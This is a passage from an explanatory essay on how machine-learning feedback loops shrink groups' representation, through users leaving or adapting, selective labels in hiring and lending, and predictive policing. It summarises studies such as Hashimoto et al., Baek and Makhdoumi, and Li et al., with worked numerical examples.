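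In the employer's records, women who never saw the job advertisement look the same as women who saw it and decided not to apply. A model trained on those records could predict that women are less interested in the job, even though women who saw the advertisement applied at the same rate as men who saw it. Role models or encouragement would do little to help. The employer would need to know how many women and men saw the advertisement, and either pay more to reach women or advertise elsewhere.

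## How people stop using a system or contributing to it

Someone whose voice assistant keeps mishearing her can give up on it, whereas a woman who never sees a job advertisement cannot react to it. If speakers of one dialect give up more often than others, the company collects fewer recordings of that dialect, and its next model may mishear the remaining speakers even more. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model, based on this idea, of how a group's share of users changes. Similar reasoning applies to people who supply content, such as musicians and Wikipedia editors, but there is less evidence about them.

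### Users who leave and users who arrive

In the model, developers retrain a system in rounds, each time on data from its current users. The size of each group follows one equation:

users next round = users this round × retention + new arrivals

Retention is the share of a group's users who return in the next round. It falls as the system makes more errors for that group. In the simplest model, retention equals 1 minus the error rate, so if the system gets 20 percent of a group's requests wrong, 20 percent of the group leaves.

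Suppose that 800 people from a majority and 200 from a minority join in every round, and that the error rates are 10 and 20 percent:

| | Majority users | Minority users | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| After 1 round | 1,520 | 360 | 19.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 2,168 | 488 | 18.4% |
| After 3 rounds | 2,751 | 590 | 17.7% |
| Long run | 8,000 | 1,000 | 11.1% |

A group stops growing when as many people leave as join, which happens when its size equals its arrivals divided by its error rate. Doubling the error rate therefore halves the number of users. The minority ends up with a representation gap of almost 9 points in the user base, even though its members keep joining at the same rate and the system never gets worse for them.

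### When a small gap grows

The error rates in that example were fixed, but a feedback loop requires a group's error rate to depend on its share of the data. For example, two groups might each get 100 new users per round. When their shares are equal, both have an error rate of 20 percent and stay at 500 users. Then, by chance, one group falls to 480 and the other rises to 520.

What happens next depends on how much the model's error rates change as the smaller group loses share. In the first row below, every percentage point of share that the smaller group has lost raises its error rate by 0.2 points and lowers the other group's by the same amount. In the second row, both changes are 1 point.

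| Extra error per point of share lost | Smaller group's share at start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 48.0% | 48.2% | 48.4% | 48.5% | 50% |
| 1 point | 48.0% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 25% |

The last figure depends on the error rates levelling off at 30 and 10 percent. Otherwise, the gap would keep growing until the larger group had no errors.

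For small gaps in this example, the feedback gain is the retention rate plus half of the extra error, so it is 0.9 in the first row and 1.3 in the second. Most of the gain comes from retention, because users who stay carry the old imbalance into the next round. A gap therefore grows more easily in a service that keeps more of its users. If the service keeps 95 percent of them, an extra error of just over 0.1 points per point of share is enough to make a gap grow, though slowly.

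Hashimoto and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. A system that starts out treating two equally large groups equally well is in an unstable balance if the model is sensitive enough to each group's share of users and users are sensitive enough to errors. Random fluctuations then determine which group loses. In their simulation, a single straight line could classify both groups accurately, but the best line for one group did no better than chance on the other. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. For a company that retrains its model every month, 300 rounds take 25 years, so the product may be retired before accuracy falls.

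The stability of the balance between groups also depends on the kind of model. A system might have to give everyone the same number when half of its users want −1 and half want 1. If it gives the average, its answer shifts gradually as one group grows, but if it gives the median, its answer jumps to the larger group's number as soon as that group has one extra member. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that with the median, the balance is unstable however users respond to errors. A classifier that always outputs the most likely class can jump in a similar way.

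### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the error of the worst-off group, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, because minimising the average error favours large groups. This is difficult because an online service often doesn't know which group a user belongs to.

Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, does not need this information. The developer chooses the smallest group size to protect, say 20 percent of users, and trains the model to do well even if the examples it handles worst were given more weight. In practice, training ignores every example whose error is below a cutoff and, for the others, squares the amount by which the error exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, an example with an error of 0.5 counts for 0.01 and one with an error of 1 counts for 0.36. The method puts an upper limit on the error of any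 group at least as large as the chosen minimum. In the simulation above, it kept the worse-off group's accuracy at about 80 percent.

Because of its design, the method cannot distinguish a neglected minority from mislabelled or malicious data, which also produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to historically disadvantaged groups.

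They tested it on a text-completion system that suggests the next word. They trained ten versions on 366,361 tweets, using either standard training or their own method, with African American English making up between 10 and 90 percent of the tweets. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then used one version to type out ten tweets in either African American or Standard American English. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would continue to use such a system. The researchers collected feedback from 1,000 users, 50 for each combination of dialect and version.

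For African American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70 to 85 percent, with only a slight loss for Standard American English. If those retention rates lasted, the group would level off at 6.7 times the number of users who arrive each round, instead of 3.3 times, so a moderate rise in retention would double its size.

But nobody in this experiment actually left. The researchers measured "retention" with a yes-or-no question whose answer had no consequences for the worker, and they simulated the later rounds from these answers. They also assigned the dialect, so workers typing African American English did not necessarily speak it. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so developers may be minimising a slightly different error from the one that makes people leave.

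### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the same equation to test whether a company can keep its users by adopting a standard fairness rule. In their model, a decision-maker accepts everyone whose score is above a cutoff and tries to make as few mistakes as possible overall, subject to one of several rules: both groups must have the same cutoff, the same selection rate, or the same rate of wrongly accepted people.

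Each of these rules ties the two cutoffs together, so the decision-maker has to compromise, and the compromise moves towards what suits the larger group. Zhang and colleagues proved that if errors drive people away, a group whose share begins to shrink will keep losing share in every later round until the system settles. The proof assumes that the system starts out nearly empty and that the groups' scores follow certain patterns. In simulations with invented scores, one group came to dominate the system, in some cases even though more members of the other group were joining.

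Only a rule that equalised the groups' error rates kept each group's share of users in line with its share of arrivals. But a developer could satisfy that rule in two ways. In the earlier example with 800 majority and 200 minority arrivals, lowering the minority's error rate to 10 percent would leave 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority users in the long run. Raising the majority's error rate to 20 percent would leave 4,000 and 1,000. The minority makes up 20 percent of users either way, but the second option halves the number of majority users without making the minority any better off.

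Equal error rates keep the groups' shares stable here because errors make people leave. If loan applicants leave because a bank refuses them, equal selection rates would keep the shares stable instead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever drives people away, which a company may not know.

Extra effort by the people the system serves badly may not help either. Zhang and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, the gap in users can grow faster when people gradually change their features to reduce the errors they face. Yang's experiment, in which participants worked harder against a biased algorithm, might suggest a more hopeful result. But Zhang and colleagues assume how people leave throughout their paper. Even when they tested their work on real census data about income, they had to simulate departures because the data contain none.

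### Changing one's speech instead of leaving

Speech recognition is the leading example in both papers, and the first part of the argument is sound. Researchers who tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft found error rates up to twice as high for Black speakers as for white ones. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of studies on clinical documentation, also reports disproportionately high error rates for Black speakers, for example with filler words. But a patient can hardly opt out of software her doctor uses, so she remains in the data and the errors go into her medical record.

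People who could stop using a system may instead keep using it and adapt to its errors. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Errors frustrated 23 of them, and some went back to typing messages or setting timers by hand. But 28 of the 30 said they had changed how they spoke so that the software would understand them, for example by avoiding slang or speaking more slowly and clearly.

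We cannot estimate from this study how many people quit, because it recruited only people who used voice technology at least a few times a month, had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke caused them. This excluded anyone who had already given up, and the 93 percent figure is surely too high for Black users in general. Some participants were even willing to donate recordings of their voices to improve the software, which would increase their dialect's share of the data.

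A later experiment gives better evidence of how errors affect users. Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, had Black and white participants use a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. With many errors, Black participants became more self-conscious and rated the technology less favourably, but white participants did not show the same pattern. This makes it more plausible that errors drive away Black users in particular, though people who rate a system unfavourably may still keep using it.

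Speakers who adapt to a system can shrink their dialect's share of the data even if none of them stop using it. Suppose that speakers of a dialect give 20 percent of all voice commands and switch to standard English for half of them. Only 10 percent of the recordings then contain the dialect. A developer who tracks only how many users leave would miss this drop. The company's statistics may also overstate how well the software serves these speakers, because it understands the commands they give in standard English.

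Writing assistants can have a similar effect on text, since a suggested phrase is easier to accept than to replace. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked Indian and American participants to write about cultural topics with or without AI suggestions. The Indian participants still produced text, but the suggestions moved it towards American styles, so it contained less of what distinguishes their style from the majority's.

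A writing assistant can reduce a dialect's share of online text without causing a continuing decline. If a dialect accounts for 20 percent of the posts on a website and an assistant turns a quarter of those into standard English, the dialect's share falls to 15 percent and stays there, as long as its speakers continue to write and the assistant's influence doesn't change. For the share to fall further, the next assistant would have to convert more of the dialect posts, or writers would have to adopt the new style permanently. An experiment with a single session cannot detect either change.

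### Why women use generative AI less

Women use generative AI less than men do. *When AI Met Gender*, by Seo and Chung, gives three reasons: women rate their own competence with AI lower, see greater risks in it and, because they do more unpaid care work, have less time to learn it. These reasons differ from those in cases where people leave a system because it serves them badly.

Women may also be judged more harshly than men for using AI at work. Seo and Chung cite a British study in which evaluators saw identical CVs written with the help of AI. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's, and they took a man's use of AI as a sign of initiative. Managers also encourage men more often than women to use AI. If colleagues think less of a woman for using a chatbot, it can be sensible for her to avoid it, however good it is.

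The gender gap in use has also changed quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and their co-authors, classified users by first name and found that people with typically feminine names were a clear minority at the start of 2024 but slightly more than half by the middle of 2025. The study covers only one product, infers gender from names, and counts users rather than measuring how much they use it, so it doesn't rule out a gap in use at work. But the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe would have widened the gap among ChatGPT's users, and the gap closed instead.

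On this evidence, doubts about risk, a lack of time and confidence, and the reactions of colleagues explain more of the gap than errors do. Seo and Chung do not list cost among the main reasons. In the equation from the first section, the main reasons mostly belong to the outside causes, *c*, rather than the feedback gain, *a*. Women's lower use may still leave a company with fewer of their conversations to train on, but the loop ends there if the resulting errors have little influence on who stays. A more accurate model would therefore do less to close the gap than training staff during working hours, or having managers encourage women as much as men.

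### Musicians whom listeners rarely reach

A recommender system, which chooses what to show people from a large catalogue, affects two groups. On a music service, listeners may get poor recommendations, and musicians may get few listeners.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated several algorithms and found that repeated recommendation moved women, a minority of the users, further from their original preferences than it moved men. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) simulated music recommendations across countries. Most of the algorithms reduced the share of local artists, and users in less represented countries such as Finland were worst affected in the long run. Some preserved the average shares of local and American music but did not match the tastes of individual countries.

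A fair share of the recommendations is not enough for musicians who appear at the bottom of the list. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, studied a widely used algorithm with listening records from the music website Last.fm. Women made up 25.4 percent of the artists it recommended, almost exactly their share of users' past listening. Yet the first woman on a user's list came after an average of 6.8 men, whereas the first man came after 0.6 women. Because women are scarce in the catalogue, even a random order would put 3.3 men ahead of the first woman, but that is about half as many as the algorithm did.

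Position matters because people mostly choose from the top of a list. For example, a playlist might have 12 songs, with the only three by women in places 7, 9 and 11. If 60 percent of listeners stop after six songs and the others hear all 12, women have 25 percent of the playlist but only 14 percent of the plays used to train the next model.

Ferraro and colleagues also interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. Most did not want platforms to steer listeners towards particular genres, but all nine agreed that platforms should promote women. Some thought the change should be gradual so that listeners would not resent it. The researchers therefore tried moving every man on the recommendation list down by a fixed number of places. They simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to all ten recommended artists and the algorithm retrained on the result.

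| Places each man moves down | Rise in women's share of recommendations | Loss of ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Almost 2 points | 4.9% |
| 20 | More than 6 points | 15.0% |

The rise is measured against women's share of users' original listening. As the rounds went on, the algorithm itself began to recommend more women, and the correction had to move fewer artists. With a push such as this correction, the feedback loop that can keep women at the bottom of the list can also help move them up.

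Real users don't listen to everything a platform recommends. In a follow-up simulation, *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer varied how users choose what to listen to and found that this affected fairness over time less than the re-ranking method did. Baumann proposes ways listeners could coordinate their behaviour to make a streaming platform recommend emerging artists more often.

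The discouragement loop needs one more step, in which women who get fewer plays release less music. The simulation in *Break the Loop* keeps the same artists throughout, so none of them can give up. The step is plausible because fewer plays mean less income and less evidence that anyone is listening. But a musician may instead respond by releasing more songs, touring or finding an audience elsewhere. A platform could test this by randomly raising the ranking of some little-known artists and comparing how much new music they and the others release over the next few years.

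### The end of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Editors of a small-language Wikipedia may have more reason to give up, because poor machine text can bury their work. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers. In September 2025, the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), most of the articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the site with machine translations, first from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of the text was nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete the nonsense.

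This could become a loop. Developers commonly train language models and machine translators on Wikipedia, and for a language with little other text online, a few thousand bad sentences can be a sizeable part of the data. A translator trained on them produces more bad sentences, which someone pastes into new articles. Greenlandic speakers who find nonsense on the site have little reason to read the site, let alone write for it, so less and less of the text comes from people who know the language.

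The history of the site supports only part of this account. Just one or two Greenlandic users had ever contributed over two decades, so there was never a community of writers for machine translation to drive away. The decision mentions a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland, but not its cause. Bad articles may have made that attitude worse. The lack of writers came mainly from outside the feedback loop. It left the site with almost nobody to remove machine text, which may have made it harder to recruit anyone.

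The case also shows why the amount of text is a poor measure of how well a dataset represents a language. Every machine-translated article added text that looked like Greenlandic to the web, which would have made the language seem less underrepresented in a dataset. A developer would need to know how much of the text a Greenlandic speaker had written, or could at least understand.

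## How a model learns only from the people it selects

A group can disappear from the training data even if all its members keep applying. This happens because an employer sees only the performance of the people it hires, a problem called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. If a model underpredicts a group's performance and the employer therefore rejects its members, the employer never gets data showing that they would have succeeded.

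### Why underpredictions outlast overpredictions

Suppose two groups apply for the same job and half of each group would do it well. An employer hires everyone whose predicted chance of success is at least 40 percent. Its model predicts 60 percent for the first group, so the employer hires all 100 applicants, sees 50 succeed and corrects the prediction. For the second group, the model predicts 35 percent. The employer hires nobody and gets no new data, so the prediction is the same a year later. If the error had been smaller and the model had predicted 45 percent, the employer would have hired people from the second group and corrected that prediction too.

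Selective labels turn random errors into a bias towards underestimating groups, because only overestimates lead to new hires, whose results can correct the error. Suppose that an employer tries out ten people from each of many groups and keeps hiring from a group only if at least four of them succeed. If the true success rate is 50 percent everywhere, about 17 percent of the groups will have three successes or fewer, and the employer will never hire from them again. If it tried out 100 people from each group and required 40 successes, it would wrongly give up on fewer than 2 percent of the groups.

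Companies that build hiring software have to handle the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) describe two common shortcuts. One is to predict whom the recruiters chose, and the other is to record everyone they rejected as a failure. The second can turn a past gap in selection into a predicted gap in ability. If recruiters chose 20 of 100 applicants from one group and 10 of 100 from another, and half of those chosen in each group succeeded, the model learns success rates of 10 and 5 percent. Li and colleagues cite research that found such methods tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

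Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by giving more weight to the selected people who most resemble the rejected ones. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections often fail here, even if the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if an employer has never hired anyone like the applicants it rejected, there is nobody to give more weight to.

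### How a firm loses the ability to judge a group

Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, built a model of hiring around one assumption, that a firm is better at judging applicants from groups it has recently hired from. Recent hires show the firm which applicants turn out well. They may also help to assess others, as when graduates of a college know what a good grade from that college is. Each round of the model has four steps:

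1. The firm sees a signal of each applicant's skill, which is the true skill plus random noise. Skill has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group. The noise has a variance of *v*, which can differ between groups.
2. The firm's best estimate of the applicant's skill is the signal divided by 1 + *v*. This is Phelps's formula for combining a test score with a group average, with the average set to zero.
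3. The firm hires everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff τ, which is higher than the average skill. It therefore hires a share *q* = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + *v*)) of the group, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*.
4. The noise in the next round is *v* = 1/(*Pq*)^*b*. Here *P* is the size of the group, so *Pq* is the number of people hired, and *b* determines how quickly noise falls as hiring rises.

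Noise reduces hiring because the cutoff is above average skill. When the signal is noisier, the firm's estimates are closer to the average, so fewer clear the cutoff. The firm is right about the group's average skill, but it underpredicts how many people in the group are good enough to hire.

Take a group of size 20 (the units are arbitrary), with a cutoff of 1 and *b* also at 1. A firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 15.9 percent of the group. With noise, the formulas give the following hiring rates for two slightly different starting points:

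| Round | Noise starts at 3.5 | Noise starts at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 0% |
| Long run | 11.6% | 0% |

The tipping point is a noise variance of about 4.04. Below it, the firm hires enough people to judge the next applicants better, so it hires more of them. Hiring levels off because even a perfectly informed firm would hire only 15.9 percent, which limits how much it can learn. Above the tipping point, the firm hires too few people to keep up its knowledge of the group, and hiring falls to zero. Baek and Makhdoumi proved that these are the only two stable outcomes, and that zero is the only one if the cutoff is too high.

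The feedback gain for small differences in noise is about 2.3 at the tipping point and 0.3 at the positive outcome. Two almost identical groups on either side of the tipping point will therefore move apart quickly, while a group that has reached the positive outcome will recover from a small setback. Because the gain varies, an estimate made at one moment in one company could be badly wrong for another.

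In this model, the group's members apply at the same rate in every round and are as skilled as anyone else, so the loop can run without the third step of the chain in the first section, in which people respond to predictions.

The hiring rate drops to zero only if the noise can grow without limit. Baek and Makhdoumi also considered a cap on the noise, which would make sense if what a firm learns from one group helps it judge another. In the example, a cap of 2.5 is below the tipping point, so the group always recovers. With a cap of 6, a group that starts badly gets stuck at a hiring rate of 0.4 percent. Ceccon and colleagues often found little harm from deleting a group's records, which suggests that the cap is low in some datasets.

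### Small groups and short, strong interventions

A small group is worse placed because the same hiring rate produces fewer hires to learn from. Keeping the other numbers in the example the same, the results by group size are:

| Group size | Hiring rate in the positive outcome | Tipping point (noise variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.6% | 4.04 |
| 12 | 6.7% | 1.99 |
| 10 | Does not exist | – |

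The group of 12 can tolerate only half as much noise at the start as the group of 20. Even if both groups reach their positive outcomes, the smaller one makes up 37.5 percent of the applicants but 26 percent of the people hired. The firm's hiring has then left the smaller group underrepresented in its workforce, although the two groups are equally skilled.

Baek and Makhdoumi also let two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs. If there are few enough jobs, the firm eventually hires nobody from the smaller group, even if it started by hiring both groups at the same rate. More applicants for the same jobs make things worse for the group that the firm judges less accurately. This may matter in practice, because the average corporate vacancy attracted 200 applications in 2020, twice as many as in 2010, according to a report cited by Li and colleagues.

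The firm can rescue a group only by getting the noise below the tipping point, however long it tries. In the example with a group of 20, suppose that a programme makes the firm hire 1 percent of the group every round for 30 rounds. The noise stays at 5, and hiring falls towards zero as soon as the programme ends. A programme that makes the firm hire 2 percent for a single round hires one-fifteenth as many people, but it reduces the noise to 2.5. The firm then hires 3 percent of its own accord in the next round, and the rate climbs to 11.6 percent.

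An intervention has to last longer if the firm gives more weight to earlier rounds. In one extension, the noise is a weighted average of its previous level and the level implied by the latest hires. The tipping point stays the same, but one good round lowers the noise by less. If the latest round has a weight of one fifth and the noise starts at 8, the firm has to hire 11.6 percent of the group for four rounds in a row to bring the noise below the tipping point of 4.04.

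Baek and Makhdoumi proved that if a positive outcome exists for a disadvantaged group, one round of hiring its members at the same rate as a group already in its positive outcome is always enough to bring them past the tipping point. They suggest that this may help explain what happened after the US Supreme Court banned affirmative action in college admissions in 2023. In early data, Black enrolment fell at three quarters of colleges, so decades of affirmative action may not have brought colleges past the tipping point. But the fall is weak evidence for this loop, because if unequal schooling leaves Black applicants with lower grades on average, their enrolment would fall after the ban even if colleges judged every applicant perfectly.

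### A simulated hiring system, and applicants who make an effort

The formula for noise is an assumption, so Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that uses ordinary machine learning. In each of 100 rounds, 5,000 applicants from one group apply, each described by ten features. The firm predicts skill from the features, hires everyone above a cutoff and retrains on that round's hires alone. Baek and Makhdoumi chose one cutoff so that a firm that knew exactly how features relate to skill would hire 30 percent of applicants. Across 300 runs, the hiring rate after 100 rounds was either zero or between 20.0 and 25.1 percent, depending mostly on how much data the firm had at the start.

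This supports the idea of two outcomes, but the result depends heavily on the training method. The simulated firm used regularisation, a standard technique that pulls a model's estimates towards zero when data are scarce. With too little data, the model predicted that everyone was close to average, and the firm hired nobody. A firm that pulled its estimates towards what it had learned from other groups would be less likely to stop hiring in this way.

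Another extension lets applicants raise their skill through effort that the firm can see on a CV, such as a certificate. They choose how much effort to make by weighing a better chance of a job against the difficulty of the effort. There are still two stable outcomes. People make an effort in the positive one, while in the other their effort approaches zero as the firm's hiring does. A gap that began with the firm's poor judgement thus becomes a real gap in skill, much like the one in Coate and Loury's model. This result requires the effort to be fairly difficult. If a certificate that lifts an average person to the cutoff were easy enough to earn, everyone would get one, and the firm would hire them all without having to judge their ability.

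### When old data stay useful

Baek and Makhdoumi assume that knowledge expires because jobs, applicants and staff change. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, assume that it lasts. In their model, firms hire one worker each, one after another, and every firm can see the records of all earlier hires. The groups are equally skilled, but firms don't know this and estimate separately for each group how a worker's characteristics relate to skill. After some initial hires from both groups, each firm picks the candidate who looks best.

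If every firm chooses between one majority and one minority candidate, an early underestimate of the minority corrects itself, because eventually the majority candidate looks so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate and adds to the minority's records. But when there are many majority candidates, at least one of them almost always looks good enough. If each of ten majority candidates has a 50 percent chance of looking weak, all ten will look weak only once in 1,024 rounds on average. Komiyama and Noda proved that the minority can then face what they call perpetual underestimation, in which no firm hires from it again. For 1,000 hires, their proof requires only ten majority candidates for each minority candidate.

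Policies in this model can be gradual as well as temporary, because a hire made years ago is still informative. Firms learn as much from hiring one person in each of 100 rounds as from hiring 100 people at once, whereas in Baek and Makhdoumi's model the slower approach may achieve nothing. Old records probably stay useful longer in slow-changing occupations, such as bus driving, than in web development.

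Komiyama and Noda's main proposal is a subsidy for hiring people whose skill is uncertain. For each candidate, the government calculates the highest skill that the data make plausible, and offers to pay the firm the difference between that and its best estimate of the candidate's skill. Firms then hire the candidate with the highest plausible skill, and the subsidy shrinks as data accumulate. If the subsidy continues forever, its total cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so four times as many hires cost about twice as much. A version that stops once there are enough data on the minority protects the group about as well, and its total cost hardly grows.

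The Rooney Rule, named after an American football executive, requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. It works if interviews reveal a lot, because the candidate then has a real chance to overturn a low prediction. But for as long as it applies, the rule can also exclude stronger candidates. If a firm can interview two people and the two strongest candidates both belong to the majority, one of them loses the interview. In a simulation, ending the rule after 100 of 1,000 rounds led to better hires than keeping it and to fairer hiring than never having it.

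### Interviewing people in order to learn

Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on the records of a large American company, which received 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science between 2016 and 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their CVs. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the first two years of records and let them choose whom to interview from the later applications. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for people with characteristics rare in the data.

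| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Prediction plus bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of all applicants, so the ordinary algorithm would have given them far less than their share of interviews, and the exploring one far more. Exploration reduced efficiency only slightly. To fill 100 jobs, the company would need about 310 interviews with the ordinary algorithm, 370 with the exploring one and 1,000 with its recruiters. The two algorithms' estimated success rates were almost identical by the end of the 16 months, and the exploring algorithm did not become less likely to select Black and Hispanic applicants as results came in.

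The bonus rewards any unusual background, so it can work without information about race or gender. When Li and colleagues removed that information, Black and Hispanic applicants still got 14 percent of the interviews. When they instead forced the ordinary algorithm to match the make-up of the applicant pool, only about 10 percent of its interviews led to a hire. They think this is because the algorithm had to fill the quota within every batch of 100 applicants, however strong the candidates were.

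These success rates are estimates, because selective labels affect the study too. Nobody knows how the applicants whom the recruiters rejected would have done, so Li and colleagues inferred it from similar people who did get an interview. They checked this using the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. People chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to get the job than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting anything useful that the data lacked. The algorithms could learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. "Success" means that the same company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any bias in the company's interviews would also affect this measure.

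To see how the algorithms learn, Li and colleagues changed the data so that Black applicants became increasingly successful during 2018. The exploring algorithm detected the change quickly. The ordinary one took much longer because it interviewed so few Black applicants, but it eventually detected the change too. Selective labels can therefore delay a correction without preventing it. When a group's success fell instead, the exploring algorithm interviewed fewer of its members, which a quota would not do.

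Exploration carries little risk in interviewing because a failed interview wastes only a few hours. A failed loan can damage the borrower's credit record, as in the model of Liu, Dean and colleagues, and a person mistakenly released on bail can commit another crime. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using exploration in their hiring algorithms.

### Thin credit files

Baek and Makhdoumi's loop starts with a firm that judges some groups less accurately than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found such a gap in American mortgage lending. Using the credit reports of 50 million people, they measured how well a widely used credit score predicted later defaults. To get around selective labels, they checked whether people refused a mortgage kept up payments on other debts, such as a car loan. The score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate, by a standard measure,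 for minority or low-income applicants.

About half of this difference arose because minority and low-income applicants more often had short credit histories, few kinds of loans or past defaults, which made their risk harder to predict. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight helped much. The information is missing from the applicants' own files, so a bank cannot make up for it by collecting more records of other people from the same group, as the firm in Baek and Makhdoumi's model can.

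Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have accepted anyway. They also point to a possible loop, "credit score hysteresis", in which people who cannot borrow now have thinner credit files later. Their evidence for unequal noise in the scores is strong, but they did not measure how much of it comes from earlier refusals, and some people have thin files because they never wanted a loan.

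### Police patrols and the limits of short trials

Researchers have studied this kind of loop most closely in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime and police patrol the places it picks. The concern here is that the software overpredicts a harm, whereas in hiring it is that the model underpredicts success. But the records have the same flaw as those in hiring, because officers discover crimes mainly where they patrol.

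In 2018, Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose it starts with six balls for neighbourhood A and four for B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they discover a crime. If both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, A will still get six patrols in ten on average, however long this goes on. If A has even slightly more crime than B, its share of patrols approaches 100 percent.

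Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, note that Ensign and colleagues proposed several remedies. One way to correct such a loop is to give more weight to crimes discovered where the police were less likely to patrol. Suppose that over 100 days the police send 60 patrols to neighbourhood A and 40 to neighbourhood B, and half of all patrols discover a crime. The police then record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. Dividing these counts by each neighbourhood's share of patrols, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 50 for both. This works only if the police sometimes patrol B, just as an employer has to interview some people with low predictions.

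In a field trial in Los Angeles, officers patrolled 20 places chosen by an algorithm on some days and 20 chosen by human analysts on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. An earlier study of the trial, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), examined crime rather than arrests. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* notes that several of the researchers on that study had a financial stake in PredPol, the commercial version of the software.

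The Los Angeles result is evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more skewed than the analysts' choices did. It doesn't show that either was fair, because both may have sent officers to the same over-patrolled areas. It also doesn't rule out a feedback loop because, as Semsar and colleagues observe, the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after years of use.

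Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, based on real crime records. They compared PredPol with two simpler methods of finding crime hot spots, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. PredPol was usually the fairest and most accurate on average. But patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, and in only six and three with the other methods. The direction of the racial bias depended on the data, as PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. The simulation assumes that patrols do not deter crime and that the city's records include every crime, so it is better evidence of how the software can behave than of what happened in Baltimore.

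A short trial can miss a loop because the effect of one round may be small. Suppose the software adds 1 percentage point to a neighbourhood's share of patrols in every round, and the feedback gain is 0.8. A one-round trial would have to detect a difference of 1 point, although the share would eventually rise by 5. Alternating between methods daily makes the loop even harder to detect if both methods learn from the same crime records, because any skew one introduces also affects the other. To measure the loop, a city would have to assign whole districts to one method or the other, train each method only on its own districts' records, and continue through many rounds of retraining.

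## How model output returns as training data

When a developer trains a model on an earlier model's guesses, the new model is trained to reproduce the earlier one's errors. An employer that learns only from the people it hires, by contrast, still learns from their real performance. Labels, text and pictures can all return as training data. A photo service suggests tags, some users accept them, and a developer later collects the photos as if people had written every tag. Someone pastes a machine translation into Wikipedia, as happened with Greenlandic. A company puts a generated picture of a manager on its website, and the picture is later included in a dataset of images from the web.

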